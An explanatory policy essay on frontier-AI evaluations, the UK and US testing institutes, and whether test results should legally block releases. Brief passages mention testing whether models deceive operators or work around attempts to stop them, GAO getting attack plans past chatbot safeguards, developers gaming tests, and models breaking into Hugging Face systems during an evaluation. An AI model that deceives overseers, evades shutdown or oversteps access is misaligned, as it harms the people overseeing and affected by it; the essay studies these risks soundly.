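# Voluntary AI model evaluations and enforceable limits: when a test result can stop a release

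## Evaluations, findings and binding limits

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They can write software, answer questions across the sciences and work through long tasks on a computer. The same skills could help someone break into a power company's network or make a chemical weapon. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the companies that build these models. Laws that single them out define them by computing power, cost or revenue. Around the time of a release, the developer runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Often a government institute or an independent group runs evaluations too.

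Most of this testing is voluntary, and developers largely decide what happens after a bad result. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage the risks of such models were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements. A developer can change or break a voluntary commitment without legal penalty. Critics want the tests backed by binding limits, which are restrictions on training, use or release that a public authority can enforce against the developer's will.

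### What an evaluation measures

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, uses a format from hacking contests for much of its cyber testing. An evaluator hides a "flag" inside a computer system, and the model tries to reach it. The model is given tools, a prompting procedure and some error handling so that it can act on the system. Scoring is automatic because the model either captures the flag or doesn't. The tasks vary in difficulty and in the skills they require. This variety matters because a model's performance can differ greatly between areas of cyber work, according to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others.

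Interpreting a score also requires a comparison. The AI Security Institute (AISI) compares models with people (experts or novices, depending on the threat) and with earlier models. Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's full ability through better prompts, extra training, helper software or a way around the safeguards. In 2024 AISI conceded that its elicitation fell far short of what a well-motivated attacker might achieve. A captured flag is therefore better evidence than a missed one, because it proves that the model can do the task, while a miss may only mean that the elicitation was too weak.

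Other methods take more time. In expert red teaming, specialists spend hours trying to get dangerous help from a model. In an uplift study, researchers compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. AISI planned to test in tiers, with a worrying result at one tier triggering the next. The first tier was automated tests, run and written up in one or two weeks. The second was another one or two weeks of partly manual work, and the third was several weeks of full red teaming and perhaps an uplift study.

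Capture-the-flag tests measure a model's capability when someone pushes it, while safeguards tests measure whether the refusals, filters and account bans around that capability hold. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's watchdog, ran a safeguards test on Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026, without the developers' knowledge, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. All four platforms showed some resistance, but investigators got usable attack information from each in under 12 hours of testing. GAO acknowledged that it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or rank the four, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*.

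Behaviour is harder to evaluate. The evaluator wants to know what a model tends to do when nobody has asked for harm, such as whether it deceives its operators or works around an attempt to stop it. Checking the end result is not enough. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gave the example of an AI agent that books the right flight but makes a huge mistake in the process, which an evaluator will find only by reading every step.

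A single test can produce different findings about a model's capability and its safeguards. DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, came out of a partnership between Scale AI and the US government's testing office. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the models were right about half the time, that the best reached roughly 67%, and that models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dual-use.

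The same US office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports capabilities and safeguards separately. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the Chinese model's overall ability close to that of GPT-5.2, its cyber ability close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, and its safeguards and security mixed. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. NIST (2026), CAISI's parent institute, pointed out in its summary that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. The safeguards result for an open-weight model therefore counts for much less than the capability result.

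### From a test to a limit

Setting a binding limit based on a test involves six steps: access, test, finding, decision, restriction and enforcement. This section uses a hypothetical model, Larkspur, to illustrate them. Larkspur can break into a water utility's control systems with a little human help, and its developer plans to release it in five weeks.

Outside evaluators first need access to Larkspur. The developer might hand it over only four days before launch, supply only the public version with every safeguard switched on, or choose one government's testers and leave out another's. The last of these has happened. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving AISI the chance to test it beforehand. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their next models from AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's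 *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but it had no power to require access.

The testers then have only a week to evaluate Larkspur, so they run automated tasks and put little effort into elicitation. Larkspur fails at the third step of an attack that a patient criminal would have gotten it to complete, and the testers report nothing alarming.

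Suppose a test of whether the AI model Larkspur can break into a water utility runs as planned, and Larkspur succeeds in seven of twenty attempts. That result is only a score. A finding is a conclusion drawn from an evaluation or other research, such as "this model can break into a water utility", and someone has to be willing to draw it. A capability threshold, the level of ability at which a policy or law calls for a response, makes that easier. Without one, the testers may write that Larkspur did better than its predecessors, and the developer can argue for months about whether seven in twenty is a lot. In 2024, the AI Security Institute was aiming to define in advance which results would exceed a threshold.

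The finding then goes to an official, who must weigh it against other considerations, may have no duty to act on it, and may be listening to other people. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the US government restricted them in June 2026, yet its evaluations apparently had little influence on the outcome, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. If a reviewer has thirty days and has not decided by then, the default at the deadline determines whether the release goes ahead or waits.

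Even if the official decides that Larkspur should wait, the process can break at restriction, because there may be no statute that lets anyone order a delay, or the closest one may cover only foreign customers. If an order is issued, the process can still break at enforcement. The developer may release the model to "selected partners" anyway, pay a fine smaller than a month's lost sales, or discover that a copy is already on a file-sharing site.

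Larkspur can be released if any step in the chain fails, so more money for testers, though useful, fixes only the early steps. A regulator with sweeping powers still has nothing to act on if it has no access to the model.

### Five grades of consequence

The consequences of a bad evaluation result can range from none to automatically stopping the release. Most existing and proposed arrangements fall into one of five grades.

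| Grade | What follows from a bad result | For Larkspur |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | The developer, and perhaps some officials, learn of it | The company reads the report and releases on schedule |
| Duty to disclose | The law obliges the developer to report or publish it | The public can read about the water utility; the release goes ahead |
| Self-imposed limit | The developer's own policy calls for safeguards or a delay | The company waits, unless it rewrites the policy |
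| Discretionary order | An authority may restrict the model, and may also decline to | The official can order a delay and has to choose to |
| Automatic trigger | The finding itself obliges the authority or the developer to act | The release stops unless someone lawfully lifts the bar |

The order is only approximate, because a legal duty to disclose does not affect the release date, while a limit that a company sets for itself can delay a model for months without being legally binding. Bengio and colleagues reported that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons.

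Some related terms can apply to more than one grade. An if-then commitment is a promise, made in advance, that work will stop if a model has ability X and safeguard Y is not in place. A tripwire is an observable result, specified in advance, that triggers a specified response. The if-then commitments in company safety policies belong to the third grade as long as only the company enforces them. If a legislature wrote the same commitments into a statute, they would move to the fifth grade, or to the fourth if the statute provided that the regulator "may" act where the company had said "will".

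A rule is legally binding if an authority can compel obedience to it, whether or not the authority ever does. People also use "binding" more loosely. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which the companies are to monitor their models, commission outside assessments and set up board committees to make sure any shortcomings are fixed. *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (Indian Defense News, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and also "morally binding", but it is not legally binding on anyone.

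A rule can be binding without being enforced, as when no office monitors compliance with a statute. Enforcement depends on inspectors, budgets and the willingness to act. Strictness is how much a rule demands, and it is separate from both. A law requiring a one-page summary of test results would be binding but very mild. A company could promise never to release a model that finds even one unknown software flaw, which would be extremely strict but not binding. Arguments about AI testing often confuse the three, so someone who asks for a binding rule gets an answer about a strict one.

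### Who tests, and on what legal footing

Developers do much of the testing themselves, under safety policies they write. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025. The Associated Press noted that independent evaluation firms depend on the developers' goodwill, since the large companies can limit their access and do without their evaluations. One draft bill in Congress would have CAISI license independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that audit AI developers. A frontier company would need a licensed auditor, but Transformer reported that it would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

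AISI has never had regulatory power. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that the institute "is not a regulator", will hold no responsibility for release decisions and will not aim to designate any system as safe. A year later, AISI added a scientific reason for not designating systems as safe: the science was too new for evaluations to serve as certification. Giving AISI legal powers would not solve this scientific problem.

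CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. It made its first agreements with developers in August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum giving it access to major new models before and after release. In return, the companies were to get feedback on possible safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

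On 5 May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements with CAISI, and the two older agreements had by then been renegotiated to fit the new administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which capability tests need, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The product improvements NIST hoped would follow were "voluntary". With these signatures every major US frontier developer was taking part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, but the centre still lacked permanent legal standing.

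AISI is much larger than CAISI. Transformer put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, counting $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. It reported that AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The Associated Press counted only the $10 million and reported a ratio of one to eight. Both comparisons put AISI's funding at roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

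The money seems to bring some influence. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. This is a weak measure of CAISI's work, since some of it may be classified. No company is legally required to act on AISI's results, and nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies is legally required to listen to CAISI.

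### Changes since July 2026

CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The post still had no permanent holder in November. White House officials had already told the centre in June to stop publishing its model assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. NIST still released results on 17 July, but they were for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that was already public. By November, the Associated Press was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

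In June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a second federal testing process, with classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement for lacking any outside check. Developers who take part give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before its first release to selected partners. AISI's three tiers, run one after another, could easily take longer than that. The White House finalised the details by the start of August and has kept them confidential, and neither side has to publish results or say whether a company took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

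In late September another executive order required federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Most writing still uses the older name. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Some observers fear that the move will politicise the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it prominence and money.

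CAISSI's legal powers have not grown. Its mandate, as described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, covers guidelines, voluntary agreements, evaluations and coordination with other agencies, but includes no authority to restrict a model. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, a new White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days from October to recommend a federal response to the risks of advanced AI, so its recommendations are due in early 2027.

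## The argument that voluntary testing has limited power

Neither CAISI nor AISI can stop a release. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group that studies the social effects of data and AI, began interviewing evaluation experts in January 2024, when AISI was about two months old. That May, its *Safety first?* (2024) described the British system as "testing without teeth" and concluded that "a testing regime is only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute".

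The experts interviewed made a milder claim, that evaluations might not always change what a company does or whether it releases a model. The full study, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), drew on interviews with 16 experts from model developers, testing companies, universities and civil society groups. Their claim is compatible with evaluations mattering most of the time, and 16 interviews can't establish how often they don't. A test also has value if it leads a developer to fix a fault. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release.

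By 2026 the institute had a higher opinion of AISI's testing but still wanted legal powers. In a report published on 13 July, it credited AISI with world-class technical capacity, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). But it objected that AISI still depended on voluntary cooperation and had no connection to regulatory action, which left a gap between identifying a risk and preventing it. In 2024 the institute had wanted blocking powers for AISI and sector regulators, but it now asked for a dedicated regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when it identified harm.

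Two parliamentary committees reached similar conclusions that autumn. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* pointed out that British regulators can neither test AI systems before release nor block them, and called for a single AI regulator. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when a company's safety assessment differs from the public one.

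Most of this evidence concerns what AISI may legally do, which nobody disputes. A list of releases that went ahead against a tester's advice would be much stronger evidence. Confidentiality makes such a list hard to compile, since AISI's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. The case therefore rests heavily on reasoning about incentives, and that reasoning has four premises:

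1. Under a voluntary regime, the developer controls access to the model, the timing and scope of the tests, publication and the response.
2. When a finding calls for a costly delay, the developer's interest can part from the public's.
3. Reputation, customers, staff and civil liability do not reliably close that gap.
4. Legal power can close it at acceptable cost.

Someone could agree that voluntary testing is weak but still reject the claim about legal power because they think a law would do worse.

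### Who controls the test

A developer's legal right to refuse a test does little by itself to show that voluntary testing has limited power. The argument holds only if developers use their control in ways that change what testers find or what happens as a result of the findings.

AISI has had mixed success in getting early access to models. *Safety first?* cited press reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the early access it had requested. According to Computer Weekly, a House of Commons committee raised the same worry in 2024, but it relied on Politico reports that were probably the same ones, so the two complaints may amount to a single piece of evidence. Access then improved a good deal. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI had tested more than 30 models by April 2026 (Narayan, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*). But voluntary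 access can work well for two years and still fail for the most important model, as it did when Claude Mythos 5.1 was released before AISI had a chance to test it.

Developers also influence what a test can reveal. In 2024, AISI usually tested models by sending prompts through an online interface, without access to the training data. The Ada Lovelace Institute worried about a "bait-and-switch", in which testers examine one version of a model and the public gets another with different safety features. A developer can also choose the tests on which its model does well, or train the model on the test questions. Results can mislead even when the developer acts in good faith. If a company fixes a bug in Larkspur's filters two days before launch, the testers' report no longer describes the released model.

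Publication is harder to judge because developers sometimes want alarming results made public. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht argues that a frightening capability result also advertises the model as powerful. Developers can encourage such results through the access they grant and the findings they feature in their own documents. If so, the public may hear too much about some dangers and too little about how often a model misbehaves without being prompted to.

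The developer has most control over how to respond to a test result. Ritchie notes in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that AISI can advise a company on how to reduce a serious risk but cannot compel it to act.

Once a model is released, outsiders can test it without the developer's permission, as GAO did with four chatbots. Anyone can examine an open-weight model. Such testing limits what developers can hide, but it comes too late to prevent the release. With an open-weight model, it can't prevent much afterward either, because nobody can recall the copies.

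### The cost of waiting

In most cases a developer and the public want the same thing from a test. If AISI breaks Larkspur's filter in an afternoon, the developer will also want to repair it. Their interests diverge when the repair is slow. Suppose Larkspur needs four more months of work before it stops helping people break into water utilities. The developer bears nearly all the cost of the delay, while most of the benefit goes to the people those utilities serve. The premise requires only that such cases occur, even if rarely.

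Developers told the Commons committee that they would not release unsafe models. They may well mean it, but this promise commits a company to very little if the company defines "unsafe". The committee's evidence showed that companies apply different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether their own models meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

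Competition makes the problem worse, as a simple game shows. Labs A and B have each received a bad test result on a new model. Each must decide whether to delay or release its model without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B delays | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A releases** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B delays, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by delaying. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 1 by delaying. Releasing is better for A by 1 whatever B does, so it is A's dominant strategy. B faces the same payoffs, so both labs release and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had delayed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it does not depend on either lab being reckless.

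If a public authority penalises any lab that releases after a bad result, and the expected penalty is F, releasing alone is worth 4 − F and releasing alongside the other lab is worth 2 − F. Once F is greater than 1, delaying is the dominant strategy because it is better whatever the other lab does. Both labs then get 3, and neither is penalised.

F is an expected value, so it depends on the chance of getting caught. To deter a release, the penalty P must exceed the gain from releasing divided by the probability of detection. If the authority detects half of all violations, F is P/2, and P must exceed 2. With a penalty of 3, F is 1.5. Releasing alone is then worth 2.5, compared with 3 for delaying, and releasing together is worth 0.5, compared with 1. If the authority catches only one violation in ten, the penalty must exceed 10. An authority with poor access to models would need very large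 fines, and at some point a company could not pay them.

The numbers are invented, and the game includes no payoff for the public. Two labs that agree to wait are better off in it, but so are two airlines that agree to raise fares, so the game can't show whether an agreement is good for the public. It also assumes that the bad results are correct. If they are false alarms, the penalty enforces a pointless delay. The game omits the possibility of a third lab in a country that the authority cannot reach. It also assumes that the danger comes from release, but harm can come earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

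Real labs face this choice at every release, and of the things the model omits, this repetition most favours voluntary arrangements. Suppose each lab delays for as long as the other does, and after a single violation both release every time. Let w, between 0 and 1, be the weight a lab gives to the next round relative to the current one. Delaying every time is worth 3/(1 − w). Releasing while the other lab delays is worth 4 now and 2 in every later round, or 4 + 2w/(1 − w). Delay is at least as good whenever w is ½ or more, so two reasonably patient labs could restrain each other without any law.

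That result depends on two conditions that are doubtful here. Each lab has to find out if the other released a model despite bad test results, and confidential testing tends to hide those results. Each lab also has to care about later rounds, and a lab that expects the next model to settle the race will care little about them.

The labs' public statements fit the table fairly well. We would expect people in the lower right cell to ask for a joint move to the upper left. LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in September 2026 calling for the industry to slow down, and that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported it. By then, Anthropic had also abandoned an earlier pledge to pause on its own if necessary. However, a leading company might make the same appeal to hold its rivals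 in place, so the statements are only weak evidence that the labs really prefer to wait.

### Pressures short of law

A company that releases a dangerous model may lose its reputation, customers or staff, or be successfully sued. The argument requires only that these pressures be unreliable when a delay is expensive, even if they sometimes work.

Reputation clearly affects developers, but it may lead them to focus on the wrong problems. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that commercial incentives lead large companies to prioritize testing for performance and for safety problems that could embarrass them over problems that might do more damage to society. A chatbot that insults a customer can make the news the same day. If Larkspur helps someone map a water utility's network, a year could pass before anyone notices, and longer before anyone connects the attack with Larkspur. Customers also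 put little pressure on the developer to test for this, since most of the people who buy Larkspur are not the ones whose water supply it endangers.

Staff know more than customers do, and some speak up. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, publicly accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving AI and gambling with people's lives. Mint's columnist thought the warning had shaken public confidence. But Coxon had already left Anthropic, and other former employees told the Commons committee that commercial pressures, contractual restrictions and financial disincentives can discourage staff from raising concerns. People who have left and agreed to testify are probably more critical than those who stayed, so their evidence is better for showing that these obstacles exist than for showing how common they are.

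Civil liability could in principle have the same effect as the penalty in the game. A company that expected to pay for all the harm it caused would weigh that harm in its decision. In practice, the claimant has to prove that a particular model contributed to a particular attack, and the company has to be able to pay. UK law adds a further difficulty because, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, the laws that could cover AI apply mainly at the point of deployment and leave responsibility with users rather than designers.

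The best evidence against this argument is that companies have held back. Anthropic at first restricted access to its Mythos model because of the model's cyber abilities, and several developers added safeguards in 2025 when they could not rule out that their models would help novices make weapons. Self-regulation has also had some success in other industries, often with a regulator in the background. These cases show that a developer can accept a real disadvantage without being ordered to, but not that the next developer will, or that the same one will when a competitor is two months ahead. The premise still holds, but mainly because it is about whether developers will hold back reliably.

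### What legal power would have to achieve

The claim that legal power can close the gap with acceptable downsides is the most ambitious of the four and has the least evidence. An authority would need jurisdiction over the developer, a finding sound enough to act on, and the will to act. The delays it imposed would also have to prevent more harm than they caused.

Jurisdiction is a serious problem for Britain. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged that firms based in the United States and China, beyond the UK's legal reach, develop most of the advanced models. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes making access to models a condition of doing business in a market of nearly 70 million people. That might well secure access for British testers. It could also keep Larkspur off the British market, but it would not stop a criminal in another country from using Larkspur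 against a British water utility. The UK's market power would therefore be more useful for getting information about models than for protecting the country from their misuse. The US government has far more leverage over the leading companies, though any US law would still face objections about cost, regulatory capture and foreign competition.

The quality of the findings is a further difficulty, and the institute's own work on this complicates its case. *Under the radar?* ranked three ways governments could use evaluations, from most to least workable at the time: exploring risks in general, investigating a particular model or company, and licensing, or mandatory testing before release. When the study appeared, the institute's associate director, Andrew Strait, warned policymakers against basing decisions on evaluations alone, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace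 Institute*.

The institute wanted blocking powers anyway, partly because it thought they would improve the tests. It argued that regulators in other sectors have the leverage to set standards because they can refuse approval, which gives companies a reason to produce better evidence. This is plausible, but a regulator would have to make binding decisions before the tests were mature, and in the meantime it would hold back some harmless models and let some dangerous ones through.

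Someone also has to decide how much danger is too much. Leicht points out that when a tester has prompted a model to misbehave, one reader may see the result as proof of a threat and another may see a contrived demonstration. Two such readers will struggle to agree on a threshold. MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute put five questions to the British government that year, including who defines "safe AI". The Commons committee says ministers should decide which risks society accepts, since they answer to Parliament. That settles who has the authority, but ministers would still face the same ambiguous test results.

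The public cost looks manageable by comparison. The Ada Lovelace Institute estimated that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, and that an AI regulator might cost more because it would need scarce skills and computing power. Mint reports that AISI's annual budget is about £66 million. Industry fees could cover the difference, as they do in pharmaceuticals and finance. Delaying a useful model would also deprive people of its benefits, a larger loss that budget figures don't include.

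### What compulsion could lose

The British government has defended the voluntary system by arguing that it works. In August 2026, Narayan called the UK's access to frontier models before release "really, really unique" and said that only the United States shared it, according to ITPro's *Reports*. He added that the government would look at regulation if circumstances changed. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party had promised binding regulation of the handful of companies building the most powerful models, as Parker (2025) recalls in *Great (public) expectations*. The government has since retreated from that position, and as of August 2026 it had not announced mandatory testing.

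Cooperation gives testers more than access. A statute can oblige a company to hand over Larkspur, but it is much harder to oblige an engineer to mention that the model did something odd with a pump controller last week and that the testers might want to look there. If the testers' report could delay the launch, the company's lawyers will probably read every message before it is sent, and may advise the engineer to answer only the question asked. Testers with a week to evaluate a model would then lose some of their best leads.

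The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) applies this concern to AISI. The paper, written with people from industry, universities and civil society, recommends giving AISI a statutory basis and independence from ministers while keeping it out of regulation. It argues that a regulatory role would undermine the trust on which AISI's productive relationship with industry depends. It proposes modelling AISI on NIST and the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, which have technical authority but do not regulate.

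The fact that two bodies without regulatory powers are respected does not show that a body with such powers would lose respect. Medicine suggests it would not, since drug companies work with regulators on what a clinical trial should measure even though the same regulators can refuse to approve the drug. The companies cooperate partly because of that power, as a trial designed without the regulator's advice might be worthless. It also matters whose trust is at stake. Developers may be comfortable with AISI because it cannot hurt them, while the public might trust it more if it had that power.

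Forced access also carries a security risk, because every additional team that handles an unreleased model is another possible route for theft or tampering. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists stolen intellectual property, manipulated models and weaponisation by adversaries among the dangers that secure access must guard against. Voluntary testing carries the same risk, but it lets a developer turn away a tester whose security it doubts.

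Leaving the system voluntary also has a drawback that grows over time. Leicht worries that every alarming result followed by an ordinary release teaches people to ignore such results. If the released model does no visible damage, opponents of regulation can answer the next warning by saying that the testers were worried last time too. Leicht concludes that more testing under present conditions might make things worse. That seems too pessimistic in general, since some results lead to repairs. Part of his remedy would need no new law. Testers, or someone summarising their work, could attach a plain recommendation to each result, from "don't release" to "release with no limitations", so that everyone could later check who had been right.

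### Compulsory access and a duty to test

Compulsory access would end the dependence on companies' goodwill that the Mythos 5.1 release exposed. It would set a minimum, and companies could still volunteer more. However, it would not resolve conflicts between governments. If the White House asked a company to let US authorities test first, as it reportedly did in September, a company subject to a British access law could not satisfy both governments and would probably side with its own.

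If bad results can lead to legal penalties, a developer has a reason not to look for them, and access does not remove that reason either. Suppose Larkspur's developer thinks there is a 40% chance that a thorough test would reveal the dangerous ability, and that the resulting delay would cost $50 million. Testing then has an expected cost of $20 million, even if the test itself is free. If the law punishes only developers that release after a *known* bad result, the developer can skip the test and avoid that cost without facing a penalty. The two-lab game leaves out this incentive because it begins after the results have arrived.

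A duty to test would make testing cheaper than skipping it. If no model can go on sale without a test, skipping one guarantees a delay and a loss of $50 million, so the developer will prefer to test, at an expected cost of $20 million. But a weak test that would detect the ability only half the time reduces the chance of a bad result to 20% and the expected cost to $10 million. The developer can therefore comply with the duty and save $10 million by not trying very hard. A useful duty would have to cover elicitation as well, or give the testing to someone who does not pay for the delay.

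The temptation is smaller than these figures imply, because developers have their own reasons to know what their models can do. They can't sell an ability they haven't measured, and many already test for dangers that no law obliges them to look for. Any estimate of how much legal penalties would reduce this testing is a guess. The temptation would also be smaller if the law required better safeguards after a bad result, delayed release only until they were in place, and reserved its heaviest penalties for concealment.

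Some companies might welcome a clear duty. Elliot Jones of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the Lawfare podcast that companies and academics would love regulators to tell them which evaluations they need. That wish is in some tension with the institute's advice that governments keep the details of certain tests confidential to prevent gaming. A regulator could handle this by publishing the abilities it will test for and the effort it expects, while keeping the tasks secret.

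### Whether the tester should also enforce

If enforcement threatens AISI's relationship with developers, another body could do the enforcing. The Commons committee recommends a regulator separate from AISI that could require independent verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services whose risks nobody can control. AISI would supply the technical evidence. The Tony Blair Institute points to a British precedent in health data, where the National Data Guardian issues guidance and the Information Commissioner's Office holds the regulatory powers. ControlAI, a campaign group, would instead make AISI the regulator, with authority to enforce safety standards.

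Separating testing from release decisions clearly helps the quality of findings. A body that has ordered a delay will want the tests to justify it, and one that has approved a release will be reluctant to discover a mistake. Testers who do neither can change their minds more easily. Leicht makes a related argument for separating the people who run private evaluations from those who lobby for mandatory testing. Some private evaluators share funders with the lobbying organisations, which opponents can easily present as a conflict of interest.

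Separating AISI from the regulator does much less for candour. Developers will know that AISI's findings go to the regulator, so a lawyer who worries about what engineers tell the regulator will also worry about what they tell AISI. The Tony Blair Institute itself wants AISI to share relevant information with other regulators to help them hold developers to account. A strict barrier between AISI and the regulator would protect candour, but it would restore the gap between finding a risk and preventing it.

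A partial barrier might work better. The regulator would receive the full results of required tests. Anything else engineers volunteered would help AISI decide where to look, but the regulator could not use it as grounds for a penalty. If the engineer's remark about the pump controller led AISI to run a new test and Larkspur failed it, the regulator could use only the failed test against the company. Larkspur would still have some reason to keep quiet, because the remark could lead to a delay, but it would no longer be handing over evidence against itself.

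Dividing the work also adds a handover, at which findings can be ignored. CAISI's tests apparently had little influence on the US restrictions of June 2026, although both organisations belonged to the same government. A separate British regulator could ignore AISI just as easily unless the law required it to respond to a serious finding within a fixed time and give its reasons. A single body would avoid the handover but would be less independent as a tester. For a country that already has a well-regarded testing institute but no regulator, creating a separate regulator with a duty to respond looks less risky.

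## Companies' own commitments to stop or delay

Until a legislature creates such a regulator, the limit that applies most directly to a release is usually one the developer wrote for itself. Suppose Larkspur's developer promised two years ago to hold back any model that could break into a water utility. The developer also runs the tests, decides whether seven successes in twenty count as "could", and is free to rewrite the promise. The promise can still have an effect, since staff plan around it and outsiders complain if it disappears. How much it binds the developer becomes clear only when keeping it would hurt the company, a situation Anthropic has faced publicly.

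### What the frameworks promise

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By early 2026, eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and has four thresholds. One covers AI that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and another covers AI that could replace the rare experts needed to design new kinds. A third covers AI systems with enough access and independence that they could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe, for example by manipulating how an AI company trains its next model. The fourth covers AI that could do the work of top research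 teams or dramatically speed it up.

For each threshold, Anthropic describes its own plan, which it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and a more demanding recommendation for the whole industry. The two differ most for automated research. Anthropic recommends that developers who reach that threshold protect their models even against teams backed by leading states. Its own plan consists of security research, comprehensive logging of its AI development, alignment tests and published reports. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

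The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is an employee, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to guard the company's public mission, must also approve if the case relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little to the dangers other companies' models already pose. The same two executives propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. The trust may be a weak check, because Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's share-sale prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

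Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the automated research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong safety argument or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk, it will wait until it has matched them. A single careless competitor close behind rules out both delays, and that is also when a company is most tempted to hurry.

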